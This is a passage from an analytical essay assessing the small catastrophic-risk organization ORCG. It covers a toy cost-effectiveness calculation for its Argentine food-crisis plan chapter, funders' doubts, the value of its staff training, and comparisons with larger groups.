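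### A toy calculation for a plan chapter

The value of a chapter in a disaster plan depends on a chain of events. A catastrophe has to happen while the plan is in force, officials have to use the chapter, and using it has to change what they do. The expected number of lives saved is therefore

chance of the catastrophe × chance of use × chance that it changes the outcome × lives at stake.

The table is a toy calculation of this for a chapter that stays in force for five years, and its percentages are illustrative guesses. The figure of a million lives is rounded from Xia and colleagues' estimate of deaths from hunger in Argentina after the largest war. The $30,000 cost is about three months of the team's spending in early 2023.

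| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe in five years | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance that officials use the chapter | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that it changes the outcome | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Lives at stake | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.05 | 20 | 750 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $600,000 | $1,500 | $40 |

GiveWell estimates that the charities it recommends save a life for a few thousand dollars. The chapter is much more cost-effective than those charities in the optimistic case, modestly more in the middle case, and far less in the pessimistic case. The results differ by a factor of 15,000, and nobody has good enough evidence to rule out either end, so quoting only one of these columns mostly reflects the assumptions of the person quoting it.

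The calculation is more useful for comparing decisions than for judging whether the chapter was worth writing. ORCG can affect whether officials use its advice, though not the chance of a nuclear war. If the chapter's absence from the approved plan cut the chance of use in the middle case from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the expected benefit would fall from 20 lives to two, and the cost per life saved would rise to $15,000. An exercise with Argentine officials that brought the chance back up to 2 per cent would then save 18 expected lives. At $70,000, the middle of ORCG's price range, the exercise would cost about $3,900 per life, so it could be a reasonable purchase even though it costs more than twice as much as the report and the chapter.

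The third row is easy to overlook. Even without ORCG's work, Argentine officials faced with hunger would very likely think of feeding the animals' grain to people. But they might decide too late, and the herds would eat more of the grain with every week of delay. Most of the chapter's counterfactual value therefore comes from speeding up that decision, and a single page listing the actions in a clear order might achieve as much as the full report.

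Vasco Grilo's country estimates, posted under Sevilla and colleagues' introduction, leave out these middle steps by assuming that a country completely prevents its food shock. They can help in choosing where to work but are little help in judging the value of a particular document. The toy calculation, by contrast, leaves out people abroad whom Argentine exports might feed. Including them could make the result many times larger, if ships were still sailing and Argentina was willing to sell.

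### A regrantor's doubt about the main bottlenecks

The Manifund regrantor Joel is very probably Joel Becker, an economist by background who now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. He praised the senior staff and the projects' fairly clear theories of change. He wrote on Manifund that he could easily imagine the projects changing policy in the target countries and those changes spreading elsewhere.

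He questioned how much such changes would reduce catastrophic risk. Even if the projects went better than 19 out of 20 such attempts, he didn't feel they would tackle what he understood to be the most important bottlenecks in areas such as AI and biology.

He didn't specify the bottlenecks. In AI he may have been thinking of technical safety research, or of decisions inside a few American and Chinese companies, and Spanish or Latin American policy has little influence on either. The EU's law does apply to those companies, but ORCG was one of many groups trying to shape it. The doubt is also reasonable in biology. Better disease detection in Guatemala would help Guatemalans and might catch an outbreak early, but an engineered pathogen could emerge anywhere.

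The doubt is much weaker for food, which Becker did not mention. Argentina is one of the few countries that could still grow a large surplus after a loss of sunlight, so its government's actions would be one of the bottlenecks. By Becker's test, food was probably ORCG's best subject, but funders later declined to pay for that work.

The team made this point in its reply, writing that Argentina and its neighbours would have pivotal roles in food security during a nuclear winter. Its more general argument was weaker: because catastrophic risk was neglected in the Spanish-speaking world, its publications there were highly likely to have an impact. Neglect does make it easier to be noticed, but it doesn't make a subject important, which was what he had asked about. On AI, the team only described its contacts in the EU negotiations, and on disease, it pointed out that Latin America could become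 a hotspot for new outbreaks.

Becker's public list of donations shows no gift to the organization. Around the same time, he gave $10,000 to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian nonprofit, so he wasn't against small policy groups in general. His refusal may also have lost the team money from other donors. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a post evidently by Becker, the writer says he was the first donor to nearly all the projects he funded, and that most of them later received significant funding from others. Perhaps his support attracted the later donors, or perhaps he was good at picking projects they would have funded anyway.

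Nuño Sempere, the other regrantor, made a fairly similar assessment but reached a more favourable decision. On Manifund, he called the team's direct work "somewhat valuable" and thought it could greatly strengthen the effective-altruism community in Spain and Latin America. He considered and rejected the argument that this fell short of the standard for funding. Both men, then, saw much of the organization's promise in people, either its own staff or the community around them.

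### Whether training people mattered more

Becker suggested that mentoring junior staff might be a better route to impact than the projects. The idea is appealing because a report on Guatemala goes out of date, while someone who learns the subject at 25 could work on it for 40 years, perhaps eventually inside a ministry. Becker was optimistic mainly because Sevilla had a record of developing people, and was less sure how to value building a movement.

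The obvious way to judge the organization is by what became of the seven people on the March 2023 list. Four of them signed the emergency appeal two years later, which is good retention for an organization that began with three months of funding. Guillem Bas, the former intern, is the clearest success. In his first year, Banco Santander and CIDOB, an international-affairs institute in Barcelona, named him to their "35 under 35" list.

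The other three, Daniela Tiznado, Claudette Salinas and Andrea Castillo, have no known later jobs in this field. No one from the original team is known to have moved to a ministry, a regulator or a larger organization working on catastrophic risk. This is partly because the successful ones stayed and because three years is a short time in a career. So far, though, the training has mainly supplied staff to ORCG itself.

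GovAI, which has trained people in AI governance for much longer, reports that alumni of its programs took jobs at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. Jobs like these would support Becker's argument. But GovAI chooses from a strong international pool and naturally mentions its most impressive examples.

Sempere raised the right objection when reviewing another applicant on Manifund. He asked how we know that someone who completes a fellowship and later gets a research post at Oxford wouldn't have found something just as good without it. He also wondered whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient. Bas had a master's degree in security and technology and think-tank experience before he joined, so he might have done well anyway. The case that the organization made a difference is probably stronger for colleagues such as Mónica Ulloa, an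 anthropologist from Colombia, where jobs on catastrophic risk hardly existed.

Counted only as training, ORCG's first nine months cost $22,500 to $36,000 for each of the four trainees who stayed. Carreras con Impacto spent about $11,000 for each participant who changed career or won a grant. But ORCG's trainees also wrote 15 publications, so the training itself required little beyond the founders' time. The training was a good by-product of the research, but on its own it is a weaker reason to fund the organization.

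The team told Becker that it had written training modules and that its website had the largest collection of Spanish-language articles on global catastrophic risks. It could have tested both with little effort by recording how many people outside the organization completed a module and asking them a year later what they were doing, but no such figures are known.

### Comparison with better-funded groups

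In late 2023, ORCG was spending at a rate of about $190,000 a year. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which ORCG listed among its collaborators in 2024, has roughly $1.7 million a year from one Open Philanthropy grant covering 2025 and 2026. The centre works mainly with one government, while ORCG's region has 20 countries, so ORCG's budget came to about $9,500 per country.

Global Shield, an advocacy group for policies on catastrophic risk, is closer to ORCG in its aims and was another of its collaborators. Founders Pledge gave it $550,000, which would have funded ORCG for almost three years, to fill an urgent funding gap. In September 2024 Global Shield brought members of Congress together with people from the federal emergency agency and the research institute RAND to discuss how to carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the American government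 to assess such risks. RAND then published an assessment that became the basis for an official report to Congress.

These results deserve the same scrutiny as ORCG's. The meeting is solid evidence of contact, at a higher level than anything ORCG has reported. The assessment is weaker evidence of impact, because the law required one whether or not Global Shield held a summit. Founders Pledge, which reported these results, also paid for some of the work. The main difference is that Global Shield could spend its time getting officials to do what Congress had already required by law, while ORCG was still trying to get a paragraph into a plan.

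ALLFED is the best group to compare with ORCG on research. It released 16 papers in 2025, nearly all on how to feed people after a disaster, and says the papers are informing discussions at the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction and elsewhere. ORCG's four articles in 2023 covered food and several questions about AI. Concentrating on one subject evidently helps a group produce more and become known for that subject. It doesn't guarantee an income, though, since ALLFED made these points in an appeal for money.

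Larger organizations also tend to report the levels that are easiest to count. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025. *CFG Annual Report 2025* highlights 1,290 registered guests at its events. That is a lot of contact, but registrations don't show what guests did afterwards. ORCG has a thinner record than these groups mainly because it is smaller, and having little to show for the last level is common.

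Some funders now make single grants larger than ORCG's yearly budget. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, donors contributed $10.8 million to its program in 2025, and the program supported 15 grantees. One grant of $250,000 helped start a dialogue among American, Russian and Chinese experts, and another of $400,000 paid for work on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. ORCG had asked for at least $55,000 to find out whether its work outside AI could continue. That would have been a small grant for a funder of this size, and it would have gone to a similar problem, limiting the damage after deterrence has failed.

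### What fewer than ten people can do

A team of this size can most realistically help by supplying text when a government is already revising a plan. Officials have a deadline, and a finished chapter in their own language saves them work. ORCG got the timing right in Argentina by luck. If all 20 countries in its territory revised their disaster plans every five years, about four would be doing so in any given year. Keeping a calendar of these revisions would take little effort, and a small team could use it to approach each office a year ahead and adapt one short text to local institutions.

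A small organization can also connect people. López Ventura, Madrid's director of emergencies, said his difficulty in an unfamiliar crisis was knowing which experts to involve. An organization that knows several epidemiologists who will respond can help with that, even if it doesn't employ one. Similarly, by working with the Simon Institute on joint responses to the United Nations, ORCG could add a regional view without running its own campaign in New York or Geneva.

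Writing in Spanish is still an advantage for ORCG because its best reports contain a lot of local knowledge, such as which Argentine office monitors farm emergencies or who accredits auditors in Spain. This knowledge remains useful, although machine translation has become very good since the founders started and simply translating English reports is worth less every year. Training a few people each year fits well with this work, as long as the founders have time for it.

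A team this size cannot handle four subjects at once. In 2024 ORCG named six organizations it had collaborated with and seven institutions it had engaged as stakeholders, from the OECD to a Mexican social security institute. Six people signed its emergency appeal the following spring, and at least one of them, García, had another job. That is about two outside relationships per person, in addition to writing reports, applying for grants and following AI. A relationship with a ministry probably needs a meeting every month or two to survive a change of staff, and the team cannot have met that often with most of these organizations.

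Seeing a plan carried out is harder still. Argentina took three years to go from the food report to an approved plan, which runs until 2029. As far as is known, ORCG has never had more than about a year of funding for any broad line of work. Sempere wrote of his own forecasting group that he was inclined to prefer a smaller project that could last indefinitely over a bigger one that depended on a large funder. That preference is probably right for work on government plans. Two people paid for six years could attend the commission's meetings, run an exercise and still be there for the next revision. At equal pay, they would cost somewhat less than seven people for two years.
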